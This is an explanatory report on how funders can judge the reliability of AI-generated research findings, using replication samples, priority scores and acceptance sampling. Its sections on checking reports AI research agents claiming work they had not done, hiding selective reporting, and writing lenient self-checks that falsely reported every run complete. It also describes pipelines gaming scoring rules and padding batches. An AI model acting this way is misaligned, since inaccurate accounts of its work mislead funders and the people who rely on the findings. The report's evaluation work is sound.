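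Systems that run whole studies could greatly increase output. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one that wrote machine-learning papers for about $15 each and another, FARS, that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. At that pace, FARS would write about 3,800 papers a year. The $75,000 that IFP allows for one replication would pay for 5,000 papers at $15 each.

Even reading the output takes longer than producing it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of AI agents a topic or a whole field and told them to make progress, without suggesting any ideas. The agents produced material for 45 theoretical papers and 8 proposed experimental programmes within a few weeks, on subscriptions costing $800 a month. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that one person would need more than seven months to review it all, at three working days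 per item. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked.

### How often AI-generated findings hold up

The best-known figure comes from the builders of Kosmos, an AI system that analyses a dataset, searches the literature and writes reports. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and asked scientists to check them without seeing the system's code or sources. The scientists found support for 79.4% of the statements. The rate was 85.5% for results of data analysis but only 57.9% for statements that used the literature to interpret results. The percentages imply that only 19 statements were interpretations, so the true rate for interpretations could be anywhere from about 34% to 80%. The lower rate still matters more, because people are more likely to act on an interpretation, such as "reminders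 work by reducing forgetting", than on a single correlation.

Mitchener and colleagues chose the reports themselves. Checking an analysis against the same data also reproduces a finding rather than replicating it. An outside evaluation, *When AI Does Science* (2025), tested three Kosmos hypotheses in radiation biology with mixed results, but three are too few to estimate a success rate.

*CONFIRM* (2026) describes a set of tests that a claim about brain scans must pass before an AI agent may report it as confirmed. An audit then retested claims on data the agent had not used. Of the 65 confirmed claims, 63% passed the replication test again, compared with 15% of the 144 withheld claims. Only 25% of the confirmed claims passed every test the second time, largely because the new data often had too little statistical power.

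*CONFIRM* also covers 51 claims that the published literature supports, and its figures imply that about half of those failed to replicate in an independent group of people too. This makes the 63% figure less alarming, but the two sets of claims weren't matched, so it doesn't show that the agent's confirmed claims are as reliable as published ones.

Complete papers did much worse on a different kind of check. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine AI agents each write follow-up papers on 15 open problems in fields such as materials science, computational chemistry and plasma physics. The scientists who suggested the problems had specified what a sound paper would need. None of the 135 papers met every requirement, and 114 failed an integrity check. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the agent's own records, and in 68 the agent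 claimed work it had not completed.

One failed item was enough to fail a paper, so this result doesn't mean that 84% of the papers' findings were false. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) classified 256 numerical claims from the same papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agents' files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. For example, an agent might report the gain from a trial of reminders to parents as the gain from reminders to pupils. A simple search for the number in the files would have missed 87% to 95% of these mistakes.

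| What someone checked | Number | What it had to do | Share that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements in Kosmos reports | 102 | Agree with an expert's analysis or the literature | 79% |
| Brain-scan claims that the system had confirmed | 65 | Pass a replication test on held-out data | 63% |
| Brain-scan claims that the system had withheld | 144 | Pass a replication test on held-out data | 15% |
| Follow-up papers by nine agents | 135 | Pass every item of an integrity check | 16% |

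These percentages measure such different things that averaging them would be meaningless. All of the checks used existing data or the agents' own files, so none shows whether the findings would hold for new pupils, patients or materials. The differences between systems are more useful. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents failed on every paper. A funder therefore learns very little about a paper's reliability from knowing only that AI wrote it.

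### Which selection criteria stop working

Citations are the first measure to fail. Candidate D scored zero on RVCn because it was a week old, and a funder that receives thousands of new preprints a month will have thousands of candidates tied with D at zero. Waiting for citations may not help, because AI systems that write papers also choose which papers to cite. A pipeline (a particular AI system with its tools, data and instructions) could cite its own findings enough to give them a respectable citation record in a few weeks.

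Sample size also becomes a poor guide to which findings to doubt, because an AI system can analyse records on 500,000 people as easily as records on 50. If an agent tests 1,000 relationships in the larger dataset and none of them exists, about 50 will still have a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and about 5 will have one below 0.005. Adding more people would not reduce either number, and a large sample doesn't prevent errors such as copying a result from the wrong run. RVCn would still rank these findings near the bottom, because it gives lower priority to findings from larger samples.

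An AI agent that reports a relationship may not mention the others it tried. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite an evaluation in which agents ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result for each dataset, disclosing little or nothing about the selection. Once the evaluators removed the effect of that selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

Good writing used to be somewhat reassuring, because a careful, well-illustrated paper took months of skilled work. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, Jiaqi Ma argues that this effort acted as a rough filter on unreliable work. AI has removed most of the effort of producing a plausible paper but has not made checking one equally easy. Clear prose and neat figures now mostly reflect which model wrote the paper, so they are a poor guide for funders deciding what to check.

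Published scoring rules are also easier to exploit when AI systems write the papers. Suppose a funder's screening program lets through 10% of unreliable papers, and each rewrite of a paper has a fresh 10% chance of passing. A human author might not bother to rewrite, but an AI pipeline can produce ten versions in an afternoon, with a 65% chance that at least one passes. A funder can keep the program private and allow only one submission of each finding.

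Asking more AI systems to judge a finding adds less than it seems to. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a panel of nine model judges that made the same mistakes so often that the panel was worth about two independent votes. If errors were equally correlated between every pair of judges, the correlation would be about 0.44, and even 100 such judges would be worth only about 2.3 votes. Errors may be more or less correlated among newer models, so a funder should measure the correlation again before relying on a panel.

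An agent can also carry errors from its work into its checks. In one run that Lee and colleagues examined, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of the list it used to launch them. It then wrote a program to confirm that every experiment had finished, but gave it the same incomplete list, so the program reported that all 41 runs were complete. Lee and colleagues found overly lenient self-checking in 58 of the 64 runs they inspected.

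Who made the checker also matters. Lee and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra as the judge, though it was also the agent with the best results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had another company's model regrade 30 of the papers. That model ranked the groups of agents in the same order, which is somewhat reassuring, but it passed twice as many papers. A funder can therefore use such a judge to compare pipelines, but its pass rate is not a reliable estimate of the share of papers that are sound.

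### Estimating the reliability of a whole pipeline

Findings from one AI pipeline can share errors because they come from the same model, tools and instructions. This is a problem for checkers, but it also makes replication more informative. A pipeline that treats absent pupils as having scored zero will probably do so in every school dataset it analyses, so a failed replication that exposes this mistake is a reason to doubt the pipeline's other school findings. If 5,000 laboratories had each produced one finding, we would learn little about the other 4,999 from one failed replication.

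Suppose pipelines X and Y have each produced 5,000 findings. A funder draws 20 from each at random and pays for replications. For X, 18 hold, and for Y, 9 hold. If the funder started out thinking every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely (a uniform prior), its estimate of each pipeline's reliability is

(findings that held + 1) / (findings replicated + 2)

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Findings replicated | 20 | 20 |
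| Findings that held | 18 | 9 |
| Estimated reliability | 19/22 = 86% | 10/22 = 45% |
| 95% interval | 70% to 97% | 26% to 66% |
| Expected to hold out of 5,000 | About 4,300 | About 2,300 |

The 40 replications would cost $3 million at $75,000 each, while replicating all 10,000 findings would cost $750 million. The intervals are wide, but the funder can be more than 99% sure that X is the more reliable pipeline.

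This changes which individual findings deserve a replication. In the earlier example, a school district would gain $300,000 from a purchase if a finding is true and lose $300,000 if it is false. If replications have 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate, X's success rate of 86% implies that about 96% of its findings are true, and Y's rate of 45% implies that about 48% are.

If the finding comes from X, the district should buy without a replication. A failed replication would lower the probability that the finding is true only to about 70%, so the district would still buy and the replication would be worth nothing. If the finding comes from Y, the district shouldn't buy without more evidence, and a replication would be worth about $121,000, which is more than it costs. If the funder had pooled the two pipelines, it would have estimated a 67% success rate for both, and the district would have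 bought based on Y's findings too. After the random draw, the funder should therefore reserve its targeted replications for findings from Y that somebody wants to use.

The reasons for the failures can be more useful than the number of failures. Suppose the funder reads Y's logs and finds that 8 of the 20 findings in the sample used the step that scores absent pupils as zero, and that all 8 failed. Of the other 12, 9 held, which gives an estimate of 71% for findings that did not use the step. The funder could search the logs for the remaining findings that used it, probably about 2,000, and the producer could correct the step and rerun those analyses at little cost. The funder would then need a few new random replications to test this explanation, because it found the pattern after seeing which findings had failed. With only 20 results and a long log, it could easily find a pattern that was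 due to chance.

### When the estimate misleads

An average can hide large differences between topics. Suppose half of Y's findings are about education and half about genetics, and the sample has ten of each. If 9 of the education findings hold and none of the genetics findings do, the separate estimates are 83% and 8%. The overall estimate of 45% is fair for all 5,000 findings together, but far too low for a school deciding whether to trust an education finding. If a funder has reason to expect such differences, it should divide a pipeline's output by topic, data source or method before drawing the sample. Each group then needs its own replications, so a pipeline that works on 30 topics loses much of the advantage of being one pipeline.

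Changes in the underlying model are harder to notice, because the pipeline may keep its name. In the evaluation by Lee and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 passed the integrity check on none of its 15 papers, while its successor, Opus 5.5, passed on 4. OpenAI's agents passed on 6 with GPT-5.6 Sol and on 11 with GPT-6 Astra. With 15 papers each, chance could explain either difference, but together they suggest that an estimate may be out of date within months. New tools or instructions could also change results, possibly for the worse.

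After an update, a funder could keep using the old results by counting each one as a fraction of a replication, for example a quarter. X's 18 successes and 2 failures would then count as 4.5 and 0.5, and the estimate for the new version would start at 79%. If only 2 of the first 5 replications of the new version held, the estimate would drop to 63%. If the old results counted in full, it would still be 78%, and the funder would be slow to notice a problem. The funder has to judge what fraction to use, and a bigger change to the pipeline calls for a smaller one.

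A sample of 20 is also too small to reliably catch rare but dangerous errors. If 1% of X's findings contain such an error, such as a drug dose that is ten times too high, there is an 82% chance that none of those findings will be in the sample. Anyone about to treat patients based on one of X's findings should have that finding checked, however good X's record is.

Finally, the funder must be able to tell which pipeline produced each finding. A producer willing to change its name to escape an audit could also relabel its output, so the funder can require a version number and complete logs with every submission, and treat any submission without them as coming from a pipeline with no track record.

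### Zong and Zhang's priority score

Random replications measure a pipeline, but someone still has to decide who should check which particular claims, and how thoroughly. Zong and Zhang, who proposed the ladder of checks from a relevance note to real-world use, suggest ranking every combination of a claim, a person or team to check it, and a depth of checking. Their illustrative score is

Priority ∝ fit × uncertainty × value × neglectedness × independence × marginal gain / expected cost

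- **Fit** is how competent the checker is for this task.
- **Uncertainty** is how much doubt the existing evidence leaves.
- **Value** is how much depends on the claim being true or false.
- **Neglectedness** is higher for claims that have had little checking.
- **Independence** is lower when the checker shares a laboratory, model, code or professional network with the producer.
- **Marginal gain** is how much a check at this depth would add to what people already know about the claim.
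- **Expected cost** includes time, access to data, computing and whatever else the checker could have been doing.

The first three criteria resemble ones that replicators already use. Independence is the most important addition for AI-generated findings, because it gives little weight to a model's checks of its own work.

Suppose a district wants to act on one of Y's unchecked findings, and the funder is considering three ways to check it. The table omits uncertainty, value and neglectedness because they depend only on the claim and so are the same for all three checks. The numbers in the table are invented.

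| | Rerun by an agent using Y's model | Rerun by an agent using another model | Replication by a university team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Independence | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Marginal gain | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Expected cost | $50 | $50 | $75,000 |
| Score per $10,000 | 3.6 | 14.4 | 0.085 |

The rerun by a different model ranks first, with four times the score of a rerun by Y's own model. After that, another rerun would add almost nothing. If the marginal gain fell to 0.001, a second rerun by Y's model would score only 0.036, and the replication would rank first. A funder who follows the score therefore moves from cheap checks to expensive ones without a separate rule.

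The formula doesn't determine when to stop. A score of 0.085 means only that the replication is the best option left for this claim, and the funder would still need something like the district's $300,000 stake to decide whether it is worth $75,000. Dividing by cost also requires the inputs to be accurate as ratios, as RVCn does. Zong and Zhang present the formula as a starting point and want pilot projects to test whether high scores predict useful checks.

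A more serious gap is that marginal gain covers only the claim under review. A funder that replicates one random finding from an untested pipeline also learns something about the other 4,999. Under Zong and Zhang's formula, a dull finding from a new pipeline would score low on value and might never be replicated, even though it could be one of the 20 used to judge the pipeline's reliability. A funder using the score should first set aside money for random draws, then rank the remaining findings.

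Zong and Zhang also want people to record a first judgement before seeing what others think. This seems worth copying whatever score a funder uses. If the first of ten paid checkers announces that a finding is sound, the other nine may simply agree, and the funder would get only one independent opinion.

### Making producers bear more of the cost

Ma proposes that authors supply a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that lists the claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions and shows which of them support or contradict one another. An author usually knows which evidence supports which claim, but every reader has to work it out again from the prose. A blueprint would save them that work. For the reminder trial, it might link the 4-point gain to a particular analysis and to the assumption that teachers didn't know which pupils got messages, so a checker could go straight to that assumption.

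Blueprints would suit AI pipelines, which already keep their code and logs in files. Linking each number to the run that produced it would expose many of the misattributed numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found. Their checking program tries to reconstruct such links afterwards. People agreed with 92% of its certifications, but it could certify only about a quarter of the numbers, and most of the rest also turned out to have a proper source. Producers could supply the missing links with far less effort than anyone else would need to reconstruct them.

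But an AI system could write a false blueprint as easily as a false paper, so producers will pay almost nothing extra unless someone checks a few blueprints and penalises false links. Charging producers for replications would shift the cost to them more reliably. If the producer of 5,000 findings had to pay for 20 random replications at $75,000 each, the total would be $1.5 million. That would add $300 to the cost of each finding, 20 times the $15 it might have paid to write a paper. A careful producer whose findings are worth thousands of dollars could afford that, but one that relies on volume probably couldn't.

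Repositories have so far preferred limits and suspensions. ArXiv now allows each submitter two new papers a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its volunteer moderation. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies to the person submitting, so co-authors can take turns. The limit also counts papers rather than findings, so twenty co-authors who put ten findings in each paper could post all 5,000 of a pipeline's findings in just over a year.

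Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit lets volunteer moderators' time determine how much science enters the record, even though people using AI can now get from one question to the next in days. This is a fair criticism of the limit as a way to improve quality, because the limit treats careful and careless producers alike. A limit that rose with a pipeline's replication record would be fairer. The moderators still need protection, because they received almost 9,000 support requests in September.

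Zong and Zhang propose separating the posting of a paper from its review by experts. A repository could admit anything that met basic requirements and label it as not evaluated by anyone qualified. They acknowledge that even an "unverified" label might make poor work look respectable. But the separation would direct scarce expert time to the papers that most need it.

CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv can also suspend authors for a year if a paper contains obviously unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist or a model's leftover instructions to fill in the real numbers. This gives authors a reason to read what they submit, but it won't catch a number from the wrong run, which looks normal.

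### Will better AI checkers end the shortage?

All these proposals assume that checking will remain scarce, but AI might become as good at checking findings as at producing them. Gusev and Bernal Neira warn against treating one model's failures as evidence about the next. On the hardest tasks in one benchmark of reproducing published results, the top score rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025. The evidence on AI judges is also dated and may not hold for newer models.

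AI filters can already save experts a good deal of work in mathematics. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that searches a proof for possible errors, then checks whether each would invalidate it. The researchers set it to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while rejecting few valid ones. Compared with a vote among AI judges, it cut the number of invalid proofs that people had to read by 46%, or 57% after extra training. The researchers deliberately used fairly weak models, so stronger ones might do better.

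On research-level problems, one version without that training rejected 58% of invalid proofs while losing at most 5% of valid ones. If a tenth of all proofs are valid, an expert using this version as a filter would read about five proofs for each valid one, instead of ten. But if the number of proofs grew tenfold, experts would still have nearly five times as much to read as they did before the filter.

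Ma argues that better AI won't be enough, partly because a better generator multiplies the number of papers while a checker has to deal with each one separately. That reason is too pessimistic for pipelines, because the number of random replications needed to estimate a pipeline's reliability hardly depends on whether it has produced 5,000 findings or 500,000. Ma's stronger reason is that however good the best systems become, paper mills and careless authors can keep using cheap, unreliable ones as long as journals and employers reward the number of papers.

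For empirical findings, more checking by AI can also create more work for experts. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes an AI system that rechecked 20 published studies based on SEER, a US cancer registry. It recovered 77.4% of their claims. It then tried other reasonable analyses of 579 findings that had fully reproduced and flagged 55 for experts. They examined 10 and concluded that 9 revealed no consequential problem. Reviewing 55 findings is far easier than reviewing 579, but at that rate only five or six of the 55 would be worth pursuing.

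Zong and Zhang add that people must remain accountable for what enters the scientific record, even if AI becomes a much stronger checker. This is a good reason for a named person to answer for each decision to rely on a finding, but that person doesn't have to repeat checks that a machine does better.

Better checkers will probably end the shortage of checks for problems that are visible in a study's files, such as wrong numbers, broken code and results that don't hold under a different choice of analysis, but they can't replace the new data that a replication needs. Robot-run laboratories could make replications less scarce in parts of chemistry and biology. Trials with pupils and patients will still take months, so as the cheaper checks improve, funders will need to save more of their money for new data.

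Funders will also have to test the systems that check findings, including by trying to replicate findings those systems reject. In *CONFIRM*, the claims that the system confirmed passed the later replication test four times as often as the claims it withheld, so it was a useful filter. But it withheld so many claims that 22 of the 63 that passed were among them. A funder that tested only the confirmed claims would not have learned that the filter was discarding about a third of the findings that held up.

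## Accepting or rejecting batches of AI-generated findings from a sample

A funder that has replicated a random sample of a pipeline's findings may have to make one decision about all the rest, such as whether a public database should list the latest 5,000. Manufacturers have long faced the same problem when they don't have time to test every part in a shipment. They use *acceptance sampling*, which means testing a random sample from a batch and accepting or rejecting the whole batch based on the result. For a funder, a batch is a group of findings from one pipeline.

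### How the method works

H. F. Dodge and H. G. Romig developed acceptance sampling at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), they aimed to protect the buyer from bad batches at the lowest inspection cost. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, the US military later used the method for bullets because testing every bullet would have left none to fire.

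The simplest plan has two numbers: the sample size and the *acceptance number*, which is the most defects the sample can contain if the batch is to pass. Suppose for now that the funder can find out for certain whether a finding is true. It checks 50 of the 5,000 findings at random and accepts the batch if at most 2 are false. If a share p of the whole batch is false, the probability that the batch passes is very close to

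P(pass) = (1 − p)^50 + 50p(1 − p)^49 + 1,225p²(1 − p)^48

The three terms are the probabilities of drawing exactly 0, 1 and 2 false findings.

| False findings in the batch | Chance that the batch passes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99% |
| 2% | 92% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 15% | 1% |

Plotted on a graph, these figures form the plan's *operating characteristic curve*. Suppose the funder wants to accept a batch in which 2% of the findings are false and reject one in which 10% are false. The plan will wrongly reject the first batch 8% of the time (the *producer's risk*) and wrongly accept the second 11% of the time (the *consumer's risk*). A larger sample can reduce both risks, but changing only the acceptance number reduces one and increases the other.

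The funder also has to decide how to treat batches that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Vets face the same choice when they test a few animals to judge a whole herd. In *Strategies for screening young stock for antibodies*, a paper on a cattle virus, the best cut-off for ten animals was arguably two positives if herds with intermediate results counted as infected, and six if they didn't.

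Deciding whether a batch is good enough usually takes fewer checks than estimating its defect rate precisely. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) applied acceptance sampling to human labels for AI training data and found that it could need up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the defect rate with similar statistical guarantees.

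### Stopping early

Checking a fixed sample of 50 findings wastes effort if the first 20 are enough to decide. In sequential testing, the funder checks one finding at a time and stops when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the batch. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, described such a plan, in which the investigator sets the risk of each wrong decision in advance.

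After each check, the funder works out how much more probable the results so far would be if 10% of the batch were false than if 2% were. A true finding multiplies this ratio by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, and a false one multiplies it by 0.10/0.02, or 5. To keep roughly the same risks as before, the funder accepts the batch when the ratio falls below about 0.12 and rejects it when the ratio rises above about 11. That gives the following rules:

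| False findings so far | Accept if there are no more by check | Reject if there are this many by check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | – |
| 1 | 45 | – |
| 2 | 65 | 11 |
| 3 | 85 | 31 |

A flawless batch passes after 25 checks, half as many as under the fixed plan. A batch takes about 37 checks on average if 2% of its findings are false, and about 29 if 10% are.

Sequential testing saves the most checks when a batch is clearly good or clearly bad. Klie and colleagues simulated it on two datasets with known error rates, treating an error rate of 1% as acceptable and 3% as unacceptable. For a dataset with errors in 6.4% of its sentences, it took about 92 checks on average, compared with 585 for a fixed sample. For one with 2.0% errors, between the two limits, it took 462 checks instead of 682. Testing a borderline batch could require checking every item, so Klie and colleagues recommend stopping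 at the fixed plan's sample size.

Replications are too slow to run one after another. If each took a year, accepting even a flawless batch would take 25 years, so a funder would have to run replications in groups.

### When the check is a replication

*Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) assumes that inspectors never overlook a defect, and its calculations also imply that they never fail a good part. Both errors occur in replications. With 90% power, a replication of a true finding has a 10% chance of failing, so replicating 50 findings from a batch in which every finding is true would produce about 5 failures. A plan that allows at most 2 failures would reject that batch 89% of the time.

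The funder can correct for this with a formula in Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025), *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors*. If replications also have a 5% false-positive rate, the share expected to fail is

0.95p + 0.10(1 − p)

The first part comes from false findings that fail, and the second from true findings that fail by chance. Replacing p with this share in the earlier calculation gives the probability that the batch passes.

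| False findings in the batch | Replications expected to fail | Chance of passing if 2 failures are allowed | Chance of passing if 9 are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 11% | 98% |
| 10% | 18.5% | 0.3% | 55% |
| 20% | 27% | Nearly 0% | 10% |
| 30% | 35.5% | Nearly 0% | Less than 1% |

Raising the acceptance number to 9 lets the flawless batch pass and still excludes one that is 30% false. But a batch that is 10% false now passes 55% of the time, compared with 11% when checks are perfect. To restore the original risks, the funder would need about 190 replications. At $75,000 each, those would cost about $14 million, compared with $3.75 million for 50.

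Repeating only the replications that fail, and counting a finding as a failure only if it fails twice, would be much cheaper. A true finding would then fail 1% of the time, and the funder could go back to allowing 2 failures. A batch with no false findings would pass 99% of the time, compared with 84% for a batch that is 2% false and 11% for one that is 10% false. The plan would take fewer than 60 replications on average for any of these batches. However, a second replication rescues a true finding only if the first one failed by chance. If both teams test reminders in schools that ban phones, the second replication will fail too.

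Having several teams replicate every finding would be more expensive, and the rule for combining their results matters. If three teams replicated each finding and all three had to succeed, 27% of true findings would fail. Maisano and colleagues found that requiring inspectors to be unanimous makes a plan far too severe unless errors are very rare, while majority voting works well even when error rates are fairly high.

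The plan is also sensitive to the power of the replications, which the funder may not know. If the real effects are smaller than expected and power is 80%, a batch with no false findings will pass the 9-failure plan 44% of the time. Its results will look like those of a batch with 12% false findings and replications at 90% power. *Impact of inspection errors on consumer and producer risks in sequential sampling* (1992) similarly found that wrongly failing good items does much more harm than wrongly passing bad ones. A funder should therefore check that its replications had enough power before it rejects a pipeline's work.

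Running the replications in two groups would save some of the money without taking decades. The funder could start with 25, accept the batch if at most 2 fail, and reject it if 7 or more fail. If 3 to 6 fail, it would run another 25 and accept the batch if no more than 9 of the 50 fail. A flawless batch would pass 97% of the time, after an average of 36 replications. A batch that is 30% false would pass less than 1% of the time, after an average of 29.

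### What a pass says about a growing set of claims

The curve shows how often a batch of known quality would pass, but someone looking at a batch that has passed wants to know how likely it is to be good. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, studied this for AI-generated documents with many claims. A reviewer checks a few claims and passes the document if all of them are right. Their *predictive value of a pass* is the probability that a passing document contains no false claims.

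Suppose half of all documents contain no false claims and the other half contain two. The reviewer checks 5 of a document's 10 claims. The false claims go unnoticed only if both are among the 5 that the reviewer leaves unchecked, which has a probability of 5/10 × 4/9, or 22%. Out of 100 clean documents and 100 flawed ones, all the clean ones and about 22 of the flawed ones will pass. The predictive value of a pass is therefore 100/122, or 0.82. In general, it is

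r / (r + (1 − r)q)

where r is the share of documents that are reliable and q is the probability that an unreliable one passes.

If the documents grow to 80 claims but still contain at most two false ones, q rises to 75/80 × 74/79, or 88%. The predictive value drops to 100/188, or 0.53, so five clean checks give the reader almost no information. The share of all documents that pass rises from 61% to 94%. The reviewer would have to check 40 of the 80 claims to keep the predictive value at 0.8 or more, and 53 to keep it at 0.9 or more.

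Bańka and Chudziak tested the formula on documents they assembled from FEVEROUS, a benchmark of claims labeled by whether evidence supports them. They built 1,000 documents of each kind for every setting and simulated 20 reviews of each document. The predictive value fell from 0.82 to 0.53, as the formula predicts. This mostly confirms the arithmetic, because they used the labels as a perfect checker. They didn't test real AI-generated documents, whose errors may be related or differ in importance.

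Imperfect checks would hardly change the predictive value here. If replications with 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate replaced the reviewer's checks, the predictive value would be 0.80 for 10 claims and 0.53 for 80. But more good documents would fail, and only 59% of the clean ones would pass.

The steep decline depends on keeping the number of false claims at two while the document grows. When Bańka and Chudziak instead made 20% of the claims false at every size, the predictive value fell only from 0.82 to 0.76. Their warning therefore applies best to documents that a single false claim can ruin, such as a treatment guideline. In a database where people look up one finding at a time, 2 false findings out of 80 would be much better than 2 out of 10.

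### When to judge findings in batches

The findings in a batch should be comparable. Dodge and Romig advised against combining products made from different materials or by different methods, because their quality may differ. Similarly, a funder should avoid putting education and genetics findings, or the output of two versions of a pipeline, in the same batch. Otherwise the funder could accept bad findings because the rest of the batch is good, or reject good findings because the rest is bad.

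Acceptance plans usually also assume that defects are independent. The BSI standard *sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, for example, assumes that they occur at random and independently of one another. AI-generated findings often break this assumption, because one faulty step in a pipeline can produce hundreds of false findings. This does little harm if the funder draws individual findings at random from the whole batch, because a hundred false findings with one cause are as likely to be sampled as a hundred with separate causes.

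A sample is more likely to miss a bad batch if the funder draws related findings together. Suppose the 5,000 findings come in 500 reports of ten, and every finding in 50 of the reports is false. If the funder checks all ten findings in each of five reports, it checks 50 findings but has only five chances to pick a bad report. Even with perfect checks, the batch would pass 59% of the time, compared with 11% if the funder drew the 50 findings individually.

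Replicating a sample will cost too much for most batches. Fifty replications at $75,000 each would add $750 to the cost of each of 5,000 findings, so the batch would have to be quite valuable to justify the expense. The method is more promising where new data are cheap, as in online experiments or claims that can be tested on records the pipeline did not use. When checks are very cheap, there is little reason to sample. Rerunning the code for all 5,000 findings at $50 each would cost $250,000, less than four replications.

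*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* cites benchmarks on which AI systems missed many significant errors in published manuscripts and raised many false alarms. Newer models may do better, but a funder who had AI read the papers instead of paying for replications would have to measure both error rates before choosing an acceptance number.

Rejection must also have consequences for the producer. *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains that returned shipments cost a supplier money, which gives it a reason to improve. A database can refuse to list a batch of findings, and a funder can refuse to pay for it. If the producer can post the same findings elsewhere for the same credit, the sample only provides information, and penalties on the producer's whole record are more likely to change its behaviour.

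The funder has to choose a standard that people would accept for other research. Failure-rate limits such as 2% and 10% are reasonable for machine parts but very strict for findings. About half of SCORE's replications failed, and a batch with that failure rate would have almost no chance of passing with 9 failures allowed. A funder that only wants to reject pipelines no better than the published literature could allow up to 20 failures in a sample of 50. A batch with a 30% failure rate would then pass 95% of the time, and one with a 50% failure rate would pass 10% of the time.

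### Important findings and padding

An acceptance plan counts every defect equally. A false claim about a drug dose and a false claim about the colour of exam paper each use up one of the allowed failures. Dodge and Romig warned that sampling may be unsuitable for characteristics vital to how a product works, if someone can inspect every item. The funder should therefore take out the findings that people are about to act on and consider each separately. It can divide the rest into batches by importance and allow fewer failures in the more important batches.

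The funder could also check mainly the findings that look doubtful. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* describes a similar practice, in which vets preferentially test the animals most likely to be infected. This finds more problems per test, so the ordinary acceptance number would be too strict, and the funder would have to weight the results or choose a new limit.

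Counting all defects equally also lets a producer get a bad batch accepted by padding it with findings that nobody would dispute. Suppose a producer has 1,000 findings, of which 200 are false. If 50 are sampled, the checks are perfect, and at most 2 failures are allowed, the batch will almost certainly fail. The producer then adds 9,000 undisputed findings, such as separate findings for many school districts that pupils who miss more lessons get lower marks. All 200 false findings are still in the batch, but they now make up only 2% of it, and it has a 92% chance of passing.

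Bańka and Chudziak suggest increasing the number of checks as the set of claims grows, or limiting the number of claims. More checks wouldn't protect the funder from this producer, because the padded batch is 98% true and a larger sample would only confirm it. The funder has to control what goes into the batch. It could ask specialists to predict a random selection of the results before seeing them, and exclude the types of finding they nearly always predict correctly. The funder could also define the batch, for example as every finding on a given topic that the pipeline produced in a month, so the producer can't mix strong topics with weak ones.

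### After a rejection

In Dodge and Romig's procedure, someone inspects every remaining item in a rejected batch and corrects or replaces the bad ones. This guarantees the buyer a maximum average defect rate after inspection, however bad the supplier is. *Attribute Sampling Plans* calculates that this maximum is about 2.7% for batches of 2,000, with samples of 50 and 2 defects allowed.

Because rejected batches are inspected in full, wrongly rejecting good ones also adds work, so the smallest sample doesn't always lead to the least inspection. In one of Dodge and Romig's examples, a factory inspects batches of 1,000 parts that are typically 0.45% defective. If it samples 75 parts and allows no defects, 29% of these good batches fail, and it inspects an average of 340 parts per batch. If it samples 170 and allows 2 defects, the average falls to 205, with the same protection against bad batches.

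Replicating the other 4,950 findings in a rejected batch would cost $371 million, more than any funder could pay. The funder would have to send the batch back to the producer with the failed replications and ask for an explanation and a correction.

A producer could resubmit a rejected batch and hope for a luckier sample. With 9 failures allowed in 50 replications, a batch that is 20% false passes 10% of the time, so it has about an even chance of passing at least once in seven attempts. The funder should make the producer pay for each new sample and include the earlier failures in the new count unless the producer can show what it has changed.

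The funder can also be stricter with the producer's next batch. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes a scheme in which inspectors lower the acceptance number after a rejection and restore it after the next batch passes. If the funder allowed 7 failures instead of 9, a batch that is 10% false would pass 27% of the time, down from 55%. A batch with no false findings would still pass 88% of the time.

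Rejecting a batch doesn't show that any particular finding in it is false. If 20% of the 5,000 findings are false, 4,000 are still true, and some of those may be valuable. The funder could keep the batch available under a clear label, advise people not to act on its findings without a separate check, and let them nominate findings they need replicated. An accepted batch needs labels too, because it can contain up to 9 findings that failed in the sample. Some of those failures will be due to chance, so the funder should try to replicate these findings again before anyone uses or dismisses them.
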